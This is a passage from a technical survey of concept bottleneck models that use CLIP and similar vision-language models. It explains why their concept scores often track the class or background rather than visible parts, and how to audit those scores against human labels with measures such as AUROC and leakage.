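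For bird species, the builder can leave out the request for surroundings, as Oikarinen and colleagues did, or restrict the vocabulary to parts of the body. Even then, the concept scores can still carry information about the background. Kim and colleagues gave a post-hoc CBM for Waterbirds only the 112 attributes of the birds' appearance, then trained a second classifier to tell from the concept scores alone whether the bird was over land or water. It was right 72.8% of the time, compared with 53.0% when the scores came from a model trained on human labels. Guessing would give 50%. Kim and colleagues suggest two possible reasons: CLIP may have learned to associate the features of waterbirds with the sea, and continuous scores can carry more information than yes-or-no labels.

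## Why a concept can score high when it is not in the image

"Long tail" is a sensible concept for a bird, but CLIP may score it just as high when the photograph cuts the tail off. CLIP is trained to match whole images with whole captions, so a phrase scores high when it usually accompanies what the image shows. The training doesn't require CLIP to locate what the phrase describes in the image.

### What CLIP's training rewards

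CLIP learned from images and captions collected from the internet. At each training step it embeds a batch of images and their captions, and the loss falls when each image is closer to its own caption than to the others. Liu, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating and Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Pretrained Vision-Language (CLIP) Models*, write the loss for an image embedding $I$ with its own caption $T^+$ as

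$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{\exp(I\cdot T^{+}/\tau)}{\sum_{T}\exp(I\cdot T/\tau)},$$

where the sum runs over all captions in the batch and $\tau$ is a scaling constant. A second term does the same for each caption against all the images. The formula contains one vector for the whole image and one for the whole caption, with no term for the position of an object or for the individual words.

A standard result for losses of this form shows what the score comes to measure. With unlimited data and sufficiently flexible encoders, the loss is lowest when

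$$\frac{I\cdot T}{\tau} = \log\frac{p(T\mid I)}{p(T)} + \text{constant},$$

so the score reflects how much more often a text accompanies this image than images in general. Suppose that captions about lifeguards accompany 2% of beach photographs and 0.01% of all photographs. A model that recognised only the beach would treat "lifeguard" as 200 times likelier than usual on every beach photograph, including the deserted ones.

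An encoder that also detected the lifeguard would have a lower loss, since captions mention lifeguards more often when one is visible. Liu and colleagues explain that training gives little incentive for this because the wrong captions in a batch belong to other images and usually describe something entirely different. The model can reject them by telling a beach from a birthday party, so it can do well without learning the details.

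In one test, GPT-4 altered correct captions, mostly by inserting objects that weren't in the image. CLIP ViT-L/14, a widely used version, ranked the correct caption above 27 altered ones for 19.0% of images, compared with 3.6% for random guessing. Further training of a smaller version, with altered captions added as wrong answers, raised its result from 14.3% to 82.5%. The architecture stayed the same, which supports the view that the training signal caused the problem. Some of the gain may come from learning GPT-4's style, because GPT-4 wrote the altered captions for both training and testing.

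Adding something false to a text can raise its score. In *Half-Truths Break Similarity-Based Retrieval*, Kargi, Uselis and Oh (2026) appended a plausible but wrong detail to correct descriptions of everyday photographs. CLIP scored the correct, shorter text higher only 34.0% of the time, and 27.8% when the added detail was a relation between objects. Random choice would give 50%. They trace the problem to training that aligns full sentences with images without requiring each part of the sentence to match something in the image.

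### Captions leave most of the picture out

A caption for a photograph of a cat usually mentions the cat, seldom its tail, and almost never that the tail is hidden behind a cushion. *Two Effects, One Trigger* (Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2024) calls this an information imbalance, meaning that the image contains far more information than its caption. The image encoder has no access to the caption, so it matches captions best by representing what they usually name, which is mostly the main objects.

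To test this explanation, they built a dataset of handwritten digits that varied in colour, thickness and other properties, with captions they could control. When they put one property in every caption and mentioned the others only at random, the model became biased towards that property, whichever it was. The bias depends on how likely a word is to appear in the caption when the thing it describes is in the image, not on how often the word appears overall. Captions in LAION-2B, a large web dataset, mention attributes more often than objects, yet the usual bias is towards objects.

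This account also helps explain some apparent counter-evidence. *NoLan* (2026) examined cases in which LLaVA named objects that weren't in the image. It compared each image with the text "A photo of a [object]" using CLIP's image encoder, which LLaVA is built on, and concluded that the encoder could accurately detect whether the object was there. Captions often name whole objects, but they provide much less training signal for the parts and attributes that largely make up a concept vocabulary.

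A word for a part or attribute can also stand in for the object it belongs to. In *When are Lemons Purple?* (Yamada, Tang and colleagues, 2022), CLIP described the lemon in a picture of a lemon and an aubergine as purple. The word "lemon" already matches the yellow fruit, and "purple" matches the rest of the picture, which includes the aubergine, better than "yellow" does. CLIP almost always gave the right colour when the image contained a single object. Across 494 images of two fruits or vegetables, it did worse than chance when asked for the colour of one of them, and about 80% of its answers matched the colour of the other.

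This error depended on the association between object and colour. When Yamada and colleagues used objects in unnatural colours, such as a red lemon and a green aubergine, CLIP chose between the two colours almost at random. They found the same bias for objects and their parts, such as cat and tail or car and wheel. CLIP appears to treat an image as a collection of concepts without recording which concepts belong together. If "tail" partly expresses "cat", it can score high on any cat, even one whose tail is out of view.

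### What standardising removes and what it adds

CLIP's image and text embeddings occupy separate regions of their shared space, which is known as the modality gap. Schrodi and colleagues found that two of the embedding's many dimensions were enough to tell images from texts perfectly. Because of this gap, even a phrase that fits an image well has a cosine similarity to it far below 1.

The gap's effect on concept scores is easiest to see if every image embedding is written as a fixed offset $g$ plus a remainder $u(x)$ that depends on the image. For a phrase with embedding $t$, the score is then

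$$s(x,t) = \langle g,t\rangle + \langle u(x),t\rangle.$$

The first term varies by phrase but is the same for every image. This makes the raw scores of "bus" and "overcast sky" hard to compare. Standardising each concept's scores over the training set removes the term, so it can't explain why a standardised concept scores high on one image and low on another.

Kazmierczak and colleagues attribute CLIP's hallucinations to the modality gap, citing Schrodi and colleagues. But Schrodi and colleagues' experiments suggest that the gap and the bias towards what captions name have a common cause, since both shrank when captions described more of the image. Shifting the embeddings after training to close the gap did not improve performance, partly because image and text embeddings are organised differently. On three 100-class subsets of ImageNet, the ranking of a class's nearest neighbours by image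 embedding was almost unrelated to the ranking by text embedding.

Standardising can also create spurious activations, because it gives every concept a standard deviation of 1, even if the concept appears in none of the images. For example, in a set of street photographs, "a bus" might have a mean raw score of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.03, while "a harbour seal" has a mean of 0.14 and a standard deviation of 0.004. If the bus scores 0.23 and the seal 0.15 on one photograph, their activations after standardising are 1.0 and 2.5, so the seal ranks above the bus.

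Some concept has to rank first on every image, even when no concept in the vocabulary is visible, and in a long vocabulary its activation will usually be high. If 100 activations were independent and followed a standard normal distribution, the highest would average about 2.5, and with 1,000 it would average about 3.2. Real activations are correlated, so these numbers are only a rough guide, but they make it less surprising that Oikarinen and colleagues' model mistook a strainer for a poke bonnet. Its activation of 2.70 for "a hat" is about what the highest of several hundred unrelated phrases would be expected to reach by chance.

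### Testing CLIP on parts that are out of view

Kazmierczak and colleagues tested whether a CLIP score depends on a concept being visible. They chose triplets made up of a class, a concept closely linked to it, and a second class that never has the concept, such as tiger cats, "tail" and gondolas. Each triplet gave them three groups of images, in this case tiger cats with a visible tail, tiger cats without one, and gondolas. For each triplet, they drew images at random, repeated this ten times, and compared the groups' average scores for the concept.

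They used ten triplets from ImageNet, ten from CUB (the bird dataset) and nine from MonuMAI, a dataset of monuments in four architectural styles. The ImageNet concepts included the dial of a clock and the handle of a plunger, and the MonuMAI concepts included pointed arches and portholes. The table gives the average scores, which appear to be cosine similarities multiplied by 100. The failure rate is the share of cases where the images without the concept scored higher than those with it.

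| Dataset | Concept visible | Same class, concept not visible | Other class, concept absent | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonuMAI | 18.16 | 18.09 | 16.71 | 0.40 |
| CUB | 15.58 | 15.61 | 12.73 | 0.50 |
| ImageNet | 19.35 | 19.18 | 14.82 | 0.40 |

On ImageNet, images where the part was visible scored only 0.17 points higher than images where it wasn't, but images of the right class without the part scored 4.36 points higher than images of the other class. On CUB, images without the concept scored slightly higher than images with it. The failure rates are close to 0.50, which is what random scores would give. When Kazmierczak and colleagues used the raw score to separate images of the same class with and without the concept, the AUROC was 0.550 on MonuMAI, 0.495 on ImageNet and 0.485 on CUB, where 0.5 is chance.

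CLIP can produce the large difference between classes just by telling a cat from a gondola. In a CBM, a high score for "tail" may therefore indicate little more than that the image probably shows a cat. The explanation then restates the predicted class in terms of parts.

The paper acknowledges a weakness in its comparison. Photographs in which the part is out of view are much more often close-ups, which the paper says raises their scores. This could hide some real sensitivity to the part, and the paper gives it as one reason why its own repair, which separates evidence from the object and its context, doesn't eliminate the failures. Masking the part in the same photograph would keep the framing constant and give a cleaner test.

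Another weakness of the bird results is that they depend on an object detector. CUB doesn't have annotations that locate these concepts in each photograph, so the researchers used Grounding DINO's boxes to divide the images. Detector errors would put images in the wrong group and shrink any real difference between the averages. They can't explain the ImageNet result, which relied on existing part annotations. The probe is therefore good evidence that CLIP scores are a poor guide to whether a typical part is visible, but it doesn't show that visible parts have no effect on CLIP scores.

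### From older encoders to newer ones

Earlier work showed that texts can score well without describing anything visible. Esfandiarpoor, Menghini and Bach (2024), in *If CLIP Could Talk*, used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write descriptions that score as high as possible on images of a class. They tested seven CLIP-type models on six datasets, and the descriptions improved classification over generic templates in 33 of the 42 combinations. In 26 of those 33, descriptions with no useful information, such as "Click to enlarge photo of" followed by the class name, contributed substantially.

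Informative descriptions alone improved results considerably in 19 combinations. In 15 of these, facts that no photograph shows, such as that a bird is North American, played a major part. These descriptions usually included the class name, which builders tend to remove from a concept vocabulary. The result therefore shows that such facts can help a text match an image, but not how high "North American" would score alone.

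SigLIP, one of the seven models, makes a separate yes-or-no decision for each image-caption pair instead of making captions compete as CLIP does. It was more biased towards uninformative descriptions than the other models on five of the six datasets. On Liu and colleagues' altered captions, however, the best SigLIP model chose correctly 39.6% of the time, about twice as often as CLIP ViT-L/14. *Towards Understanding Visual Grounding in Visual Language Models* (2025) reports that SigLIP is only slightly better than CLIP at finding the object a phrase refers to.

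*Auto-Comp* (2026) found that models trained with SigLIP's loss were consistently better at matching attributes to objects than models trained with CLIP's. The best of them also shared a training dataset, so the loss may not explain all of the improvement. Adding a realistic scene around the objects almost always made it harder for the models to match colours correctly, so a score for "red beak" may be less reliable on a photograph full of foliage.

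SigLIP 2 adds two training objectives, self-distillation and the prediction of masked parts of the image. *The Spatial Blindspot of Vision-Language Models* (2026) credits these with better features for individual image regions and better localisation. *Readout Blindness* (2026) estimated the positions of two objects from an encoder's features and compared them with the annotated relation between the objects. The estimated positions contradicted the annotation on 147 of 412 items with CLIP ViT-B/16 and on 36 with SigLIP 2. The SigLIP 2 model was also much larger, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the new objectives.

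Better encoder features don't necessarily produce better concept scores. As its full title states, *Readout Blindness* finds that VLM scores miss spatial information that the encoders retain. *Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models* (2026) examines whether an encoder lacks the information or loses it when the features of all the image patches are combined into one vector. A bottleneck that uses an ordinary similarity score uses only that combined vector. These tests cover positions and attributes, so they don't show whether a newer encoder would score "tail" lower on a cat whose tail is hidden. Kazmierczak and colleagues tested only CLIP models with transformer image encoders and left other encoders for future work.

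### How the errors enter a trained concept layer

In models such as Label-free CBM and VLG-CBM, a VLM supplies the training labels for a separate concept layer. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) shows when the VLM's mistakes average out over thousands of images.

Consider the layer for a single concept. It receives the backbone's features $f(x)$ and computes a score $p_\theta(x)$ with weights $\theta$. Let $c^*(x)$ be the true concept label and $\tilde{c}(x)$ the surrogate label from the VLM. With the usual losses (cross-entropy for yes-or-no labels with a sigmoid output, or half the squared error for continuous scores with a linear one), the gradient for one image and any label $c$ is

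$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = \big(p_\theta(x) - c(x)\big)\, f(x).$$

Training on surrogate labels ends at weights $\tilde\theta$ where the average gradient is zero:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(p_{\tilde\theta}(x) - \tilde{c}(x))\, f(x)\big] = 0.$$

Now take the loss on the true labels and compute its gradient at the same weights. Adding and subtracting $\tilde{c}(x)$ splits it into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(p_{\tilde\theta} - c^*)\, f\big] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(p_{\tilde\theta} - \tilde{c})\, f\big]}_{=\,0} + \mathbb{E}\big[(\tilde{c} - c^*)\, f\big].$$

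At the weights that are optimal for the VLM's labels, the gradient of the loss on the true labels is the average product of the label error and the backbone's features, up to a positive constant in the general case. If this average is zero, the weights are also optimal for the true labels, because the loss is convex. The average is zero when the VLM's labels are correct or when their errors are unrelated to every feature. If the VLM reports a boat whenever there is water, the errors correlate with the water features and the average isn't zero.

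Four invented photographs show the difference. The backbone has one feature for water and one for a hull. The layer is trained with squared error and computes a "boat" score as a weighted sum of the two features. The last two columns give two sets of surrogate scores. The scores aren't probabilities, so they can fall below 0 or exceed 1.

| Photograph | Water | Hull | True label | Scores if water means "boat" | Scores with cancelling errors |
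|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boat on a lake | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Empty lake | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | -0.5 |
| Boat on a trailer | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Dry field | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

With the true labels, the best weights are 0 for water and 1 for the hull. The "water means boat" scores contain one error, +1 on the empty lake. Training on these scores gives each feature a weight of 2/3. The error's average product is 1/4 with the water feature and 0 with the hull feature, so the true loss has a gradient of (0.25, 0) at these weights. The layer gives the empty lake a boat score of 0.67, the same as the boat on the trailer.

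In the last column, the errors are +0.5, -0.5, -0.5 and +0.5. They add up to zero over the two photographs with water and over the two with a hull, so training recovers the correct weights, 0 and 1, even though the errors are on average twice as large as before. These errors were chosen to cancel exactly. With real images, errors unrelated to the features cancel only approximately, but they cancel more closely as the number of images grows.

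Randomly flipping yes-or-no labels is slightly different because a flip always lowers the label when the concept is present and raises it when the concept is absent. The errors are therefore correlated with any feature that detects the concept. If a quarter of the labels flip, the average label is 0.75 for images with the concept and 0.25 for images without it. The layer's scores move closer together, but images with the concept still tend to score higher.

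Schmalwasser and colleagues tested this on synthetic images of single shapes with known colours and textures. A Label-free CBM predicted the true concepts with 98% accuracy when 25% of its training labels were flipped at random, compared with 56% when CLIP supplied the labels. However, the cosine similarity between the learned concept directions and the true ones was near zero in both cases, at 0.02 with random flips and 0.05 with CLIP. The experiment therefore supports the argument about predictions better than it supports the claim that the layer recovers the correct direction.

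The derivation also assumes a linear concept layer, a loss that matches the output function, and training that reaches the optimum without a penalty on the weights. VLG-CBM's yes-or-no labels fit this setting fairly well. Label-free CBM maximises the similarity of cubed scores, which isn't a loss of this kind, so the formula doesn't strictly apply to it.

In practice, surrogate errors do seem to take the harmful form. On bird photographs with human attribute labels, Schmalwasser and colleagues found that the errors of CLIP, Grounding DINO and DINOv3 (another image encoder paired with a text encoder) all correlated with the backbone's features. The probe by Kazmierczak and colleagues suggests how this correlation arises. If CLIP gives "tail" a high score on cats whose tails are hidden, its errors correlate with the presence of a cat, which a good backbone's features also reveal. Training on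 more photographs of cats would only make the layer reproduce the same mistake more precisely.

Asking a VLM questions, as Kim and colleagues did with LLaVA, doesn't remove this pattern either. *When Prompts Override Vision* (2026) tested VLMs with questions about objects that weren't in the image. The models were highly accurate when the absent object was chosen at random, but less accurate when it often occurs with the objects in the image. Testing surrogate labels only on randomly chosen absent concepts will therefore miss many of the errors that a concept layer is most likely to learn.

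## Testing concept scores against labelled images

More training data won't correct systematic mistakes in a VLM's labels. To find these mistakes, people have to label which concepts are visible in a sample of images and compare their labels with the concept scores. This takes far fewer labels than training on human labels would. But a poorly chosen sample or summary statistic can make an almost useless concept score look accurate.

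### Choosing what to label

An auditor can rarely label images for every concept in a vocabulary, so it makes sense to start with the concepts with the largest contributions in the explanations people will read. For 20 classes with five concepts each, labelling 100 photographs per class and concept takes 10,000 yes-or-no judgements.

The auditor should draw the photographs at random within each class. Using CLIP to search for photographs of a rare concept would fill the sample with cases that CLIP recognises and leave out those it misses. The labellers shouldn't see CLIP's concept scores, and they need a rule for parts that are out of view. If a branch hides the tail, they should mark "long tail" as absent from that photograph, even if the species has one.

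Existing annotations often follow a different rule. Koh and colleagues use species-level majority labels, which mark an attribute as present in all photographs of a species or absent from all of them. A concept score that only tracks species can therefore match these labels perfectly.

The auditor should compare photographs with and without the concept inside a single class. Kazmierczak and colleagues did this when they tested CLIP on parts such as a cat's tail. This comparison is impossible for concepts that appear in nearly every photograph of a class, such as a bird's beak. The auditor can instead hide the part and check whether the score changes.

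### Why accuracy misleads for rare concepts

If a concept appears in 2% of the photographs, a concept layer that marks the concept absent from every one is 98% accurate without having learned anything. Calculating accuracy also requires a threshold between "present" and "absent", and CLIP scores have no natural threshold.

The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) avoids both problems. The ROC curve plots, for every possible threshold, the share of images with the concept that score above it against the share of images without the concept that do. The area under it equals the probability that a random image with the concept, $x^+$, outscores a random image without it, $x^-$, where a tie counts as half:

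$$\mathrm{AUROC}_j = P\big(a_j(x^+) > a_j(x^-)\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P\big(a_j(x^+) = a_j(x^-)\big).$$

A layer that always predicts "absent" has an AUROC of 0.5, however rare the concept is. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it is the same for a raw CLIP score and the standardised activation.

An invented example shows why the class has to stay fixed. An auditor has ten photographs, some of bus stations and some of car parks, and the "overcast sky" activation for each.

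| Class | Activations, sky overcast | Activations, sky clear |
|---|---|---|
| Bus station | 1.9, 1.6, 1.1, 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Car park | -0.7 | -0.2, -0.5, -1.0, -1.3 |

Pooling the classes gives five overcast and five clear photographs, which form 25 pairs. The overcast photograph has the higher activation in 20 of them, so the AUROC is 0.80. A threshold at zero also classifies eight of the ten photographs correctly. Within each class, however, whether bus stations or car parks, the overcast photograph has the higher activation in only two of four pairs, so the within-class AUROC is 0.5, the same as guessing. The activation distinguishes bus stations from car parks, and it appears to detect the weather only because most of the bus stations in the sample have grey skies.

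Eight pairs are far too few for a real audit. If a score is unrelated to the concept, its AUROC on $m$ images with the concept and $n$ without it varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{m+n+1}{12\,mn}}.$$

With 50 images that show the concept and 50 that don't, the area under the ROC curve (AUC) for a useless score has a standard deviation of 0.058, so it will usually land between 0.38 and 0.62. That is precise enough to tell a good concept score from a useless one, but telling an AUC of 0.55 from 0.50 takes about 300 images in each group. The size of the smaller group largely determines the precision. Ten images with the concept and a thousand without it give a standard deviation of 0.092, which is worse than 50 of each. When an auditor tests many concepts, about five in every 100 useless scores will fall outside the usual range by chance.

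AUROC doesn't depend on how common a concept is, so it doesn't measure how often a high activation is correct. Suppose 90% of the images with a concept and 10% of those without it score above a threshold. If 1% of all images contain the concept, only about one in twelve of the images above the threshold contain it. For a rare concept, the auditor should therefore also label a sample of the images with the highest activations, since these are the images whose explanations will mention the concept.

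### How well VLMs label an expert vocabulary

The broadest comparison of VLM-based bottlenecks with human labels comes from Debole and colleagues. They gave every model the same expert vocabulary, which removed phrases such as "a loud caw" as a possible cause of failure. They used three datasets:

- Shapes3d contains computer-generated scenes with one object in a room. Its 42 concepts are colours, sizes and shapes, and the label is whether the object is a red pill.
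- CelebA contains photographs of celebrities' faces. The model predicts the person's recorded gender from 39 concepts such as "eyeglasses" and "wavy hair".
- CUB is the bird dataset, with its 112 attributes.

They first compared the surrogate labels with the human labels, measuring precision (how often an annotator's labels are right) and recall (how many of the true labels it finds), both averaged over the concepts.

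| Annotator | Shapes3d, precision / recall | CelebA, precision / recall | CUB, precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.97 / 0.90 |
| LLaVA | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.66 |

No annotator is best on every dataset. Grounding DINO matches the bird labels closely but does much worse on faces, where LLaVA does better. All three annotators do badly on Shapes3d, although its concepts are as simple as "red wall". Debole and colleagues suspect that the rendered scenes differ too much from the photographs these models learned from. Medical and satellite images may cause the same problem, but the Shapes3d result is little evidence of how well the models label ordinary photographs.

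Two details of the set-up favour the VLMs. The researchers fitted a threshold on CLIP's scores for each concept, using human labels from part of the test set that the builder of a real VLM-based bottleneck wouldn't have. The prompt for LLaVA, which Debole and colleagues give in full in the preprint, states the class of the image before asking about the concept. LLaVA could therefore answer a question about a bird's wing from what it knew about the species. If the bird labels are the species-level ones from Koh and colleagues, as the list of 112 attributes suggests, such an answer would count as correct even when the wing was out of view. On the other hand, LLaVA lost some marks because the researchers recorded a concept as absent if it didn't reply with a clear yes or no after a reminder.

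The LLaVA version in this test is a small model, and newer multimodal models may well label concepts better. Debole and colleagues left larger ones, such as Llama 3.2 Vision, for later work because they need more computing power. Tapli and colleagues list the lack of a systematic study of different backbones and VLMs as one of the problems their framework addresses. The figures for CLIP and Grounding DINO remain relevant to the many bottlenecks built with them, but anyone using a newer annotator needs to test it, ideally on their own images, because results vary across datasets.

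### From surrogate labels to trained bottlenecks

Debole and colleagues then trained bottlenecks on these labels and compared them with a standard CBM trained on human labels. Label F1 combines precision and recall for the final prediction. Higher is better for label F1, concept AUC and disentanglement, and lower is better for leakage and impurity. The values are averages over five training runs.

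| Dataset and model | Label F1 | Concept AUC | Leakage | Disentanglement | Impurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Shapes3d** | | | | | |
| Human-labelled CBM | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.18 | 0.99 | 0.08 |
| LLaVA-labelled CBM | 0.54 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| LaBo | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| Label-free CBM | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| VLG-CBM | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
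| **CelebA** | | | | | |
| Human-labelled CBM | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.74 | 0.13 |
| LLaVA-labelled CBM | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| LaBo | 0.97 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| Label-free CBM | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| VLG-CBM | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.92 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| **CUB** | | | | | |
| Human-labelled CBM | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.09 |
| LLaVA-labelled CBM | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
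| LaBo | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Label-free CBM | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| VLG-CBM | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.10 |

The concept AUC column is hard to interpret because many of its values are far below 0.5. Debole and colleagues describe the measure only as the area under the ROC curve, averaged over concepts. Taken literally, the 0.25 for Label-free CBM on birds means that images without an attribute outscored images with it three times out of four, so reversing every score would raise the result to 0.75. CLIP's scores seem unlikely to be so consistently backwards, especially as Moayeri and colleagues found an average AUROC of 0.8 for concepts defined by text on another dataset.

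The values would make more sense as areas under the precision-recall curve, though this is only a guess because the paper gives no formula for the measure. The chance level would then be the share of images that have the concept. Every Shapes3d image has exactly five of the 42 concepts (three colours, a size and a shape), so chance would be about 0.12, and all the Shapes3d values are above that. Readers can still use the column to rank the models on each dataset, but a value below 0.5 isn't good evidence that a model does worse than chance.

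Human labels give the best concepts on every dataset, and a high label F1 doesn't mean that the concepts are good. On CelebA, Label-free CBM predicts the label better than the human-labelled model, but its concept AUC is 0.41, compared with 0.75 for the human-labelled model. On Shapes3d, it reaches a label F1 of 0.96 with a concept AUC of 0.31. VLG-CBM's results vary with the quality of its detector's labels. Its concepts are close to the human-labelled ones on birds but very poor on faces.

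### Leakage, disentanglement and impurity

To measure leakage, Debole and colleagues rank the concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the label, starting with the weakest. For each $\ell$ from 1 to the number of concepts $k$, they train one linear classifier on the true values of the first $\ell$ concepts and another on the model's scores for the same concepts. The gap between their F1 scores is

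$$\mathrm{gap}_\ell = F_1^{\text{model}}(\ell) - F_1^{\text{true}}(\ell),$$

and leakage is the average of the positive gaps, rescaled so that the maximum is 1:

$$\mathrm{LEAK} = \frac{1}{kZ}\sum_{\ell=1}^{k}\max(\mathrm{gap}_\ell, 0), \qquad Z = 1 - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{\ell=1}^{k}F_1^{\text{true}}(\ell).$$

If eyeglasses and a pointy nose are weak predictors of gender, but a model's scores for them predict it well, the scores must contain other information. In a simulation, leakage was 0.02 for concepts made of random numbers and 0.58 to 0.96 for concepts made of the label plus noise, depending on the amount of noise.

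Leakage can also be low because the scores contain little information of any kind. VLG-CBM has both the lowest leakage and the lowest label F1 on Shapes3d, and LaBo has a leakage of 0.01 and a label F1 of 0.27 on birds. Debole and colleagues make the same point about models that predict labels poorly. Human labels don't prevent leakage, since the human-labelled CBM has a leakage of 0.41 on CelebA.

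The LLaVA-labelled model's leakage of 0.99 on CelebA may come partly from the prompt. The prompt stated the person's gender, which is the class in this dataset, before asking whether the person was wearing lipstick. The answers, and the concept layer trained on them, could therefore depend directly on gender. This can't be the whole explanation for leakage on faces, because VLG-CBM reached 0.92 with labels from a detector. Still, anyone who uses a VLM as an annotator should keep the class out of the question.

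Disentanglement measures whether each learned concept carries information about only one true concept. The researchers train a random forest to predict the true concepts from the learned ones. From it they take $P_{ij}$, the share of learned concept $i$'s predictive importance that goes to true concept $j$, and compute

$$D_i = 1 + \sum_{j=1}^{k} P_{ij}\log_k P_{ij}.$$

The result is 1 when all the importance goes to one true concept and 0 when it is spread evenly over all of them. It would also be 1 if the "beard" score perfectly predicted hats and nothing else, so a high value doesn't show that the name is right. Impurity compares the same importances with those that the true concepts have for one another. Beards and moustaches tend to occur together, for example, so impurity doesn't penalize a model for reproducing that relation.

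The importances show how individual concepts go wrong. In the CLIP-based models for Shapes3d, the learned concept "green object" also responds to green and lime floors and walls. This resembles the purple lemon described by Yamada and colleagues. On faces, the most mixed concepts in the CLIP-based models were "goatee", "no beard" and "smiling".

Across the 75 trained models, concept AUROC had a rank correlation of 0.86 with disentanglement and -0.76 with impurity. These models cover only 15 combinations of model and dataset, each trained five times, so they provide weaker evidence than 75 independent models would. The correlations are still strong enough that an auditor with limited time could measure AUROC and skip disentanglement and impurity. Leakage needs a separate test because it had little relation to either of those measures.

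### Replacing the learned classifier with the correct rule

An auditor who knows the true relation between concepts and labels can check all the concepts together. Schmalwasser and colleagues did this with Elements, the dataset of synthetic shapes in which random label noise had done less damage than CLIP's labels. An object's shape, colour and texture determine its class, so all red striped squares belong to the same class. The researchers trained each bottleneck in the usual way and recorded its accuracy, then replaced its final layer with a fixed classifier that applies the correct rule to the concept scores. This classifier can't learn to use information that the concept names don't describe.

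| Model | Source of concept labels | Concept accuracy | Learned classifier | Fixed classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-free CBM | True labels, 25% flipped at random | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Label-free CBM | CLIP | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| Label-free CBM | DINOv3 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| VLG-CBM | Grounding DINO | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

The learned classifiers are nearly perfect with every source of labels. With the fixed classifier, accuracy falls to 0.54 for CLIP's labels and to 0.04 for Grounding DINO's, barely above the 0.028 expected from guessing among 36 classes. The learned classifiers evidently compensate for errors in the scores.

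Concept accuracy is hard to interpret here, probably for the same reasons it is a poor measure of rare concepts. Most concepts are absent from any given image. If the 36 classes combined, say, four shapes, three colours and three textures, an image would have three of ten concepts, and always answering "absent" would be right 70% of the time. Schmalwasser and colleagues found that Grounding DINO had trouble detecting these concepts, which they attribute to the difference between natural photographs and shapes on a white background. A concept layer trained on Grounding DINO's labels can therefore be right about many absent concepts and still miss the concepts that identify the class.

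The opposite happens with CLIP and DINOv3. The fixed classifier gets 78% of images right, which it could hardly do from yes-or-no answers that are correct only 58% of the time. It probably uses the scores themselves, which often rank the correct colour or shape highest even when they fall on the wrong side of the threshold. This would also fit another result in the same study, where a post-hoc CBM learned each concept from images of several objects that all had the concept. It got only 70% of the concepts right on single objects, but the fixed classifier reached 0.99. Reporting AUROC alongside accuracy would have separated poor thresholds from poor rankings.

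Few real tasks have an exact rule for predicting the class from the concepts. But an auditor could use a field guide to write an approximate rule for a bird species, then compare the rule's accuracy when applied to human concept labels with its accuracy when applied to the model's concept scores.

### When a measure of systematic error disagrees

The gradient derivation for surrogate labels implies that label errors do harm when they go along with the backbone's features. Schmalwasser and colleagues turned this into a measure. For concept $k$, let $\delta_k$ be the surrogate label minus the true label, and let $f_j$ be the activation of the backbone's neuron $j$. They compute the absolute correlation

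$$|\rho_{kj}| = |\mathrm{corr}(\delta_k, f_j)|$$

over the images and average it. On Elements, the average was 0.142 for Grounding DINO, 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3. By this criterion Grounding DINO is the best of the three annotators, and the researchers say so, yet its labels produced by far the worst result with the fixed classifier.

Part of the explanation is that a correlation doesn't depend on the size of the errors. Halving every error would leave $\rho$ unchanged. The quantity in the derivation is the average product of error and activation, which can be written as

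$$\mathbb{E}[\delta_k f_j] = \rho_{kj}\,\sigma(\delta_k)\,\sigma(f_j) + \mathbb{E}[\delta_k]\,\mathbb{E}[f_j],$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. The measure keeps $\rho_{kj}$ and drops everything else, including the average error $\mathbb{E}[\delta_k]$, which is large and negative for a concept that a detector mostly misses. Schmalwasser and colleagues do report the size of the errors separately and state that concepts become unreliable when both size and correlation are high, but their ranking uses only the correlation.

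Averaging over concepts hides failures too. Grounding DINO labelled "triangle" and "blue" perfectly, but the fixed classifier needs shape, colour and texture to all be right, so a few undetected concepts can cause it to misclassify most of the classes. The three averages are also so close that the ranking may not mean much.

Another problem is that the measure is computed for one neuron at a time, while the concept layer combines neurons. Suppose a concept is present in half the images and a quarter of its labels are flipped at random. The errors then have a correlation of -0.5 with any neuron that detects the concept perfectly. Schmalwasser and colleagues nevertheless found almost no correlation in their random-flip baseline. This may be because no single neuron in their backbone detects a concept well, in which case the measure could also understate a VLM's systematic errors.

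Computing the errors requires true labels for the concepts. An auditor who has those labels can learn more by calculating the AUROC of the scores than from the correlations. The correlations are more useful afterwards, for finding which features accompany the errors.

### Concepts learned from another dataset

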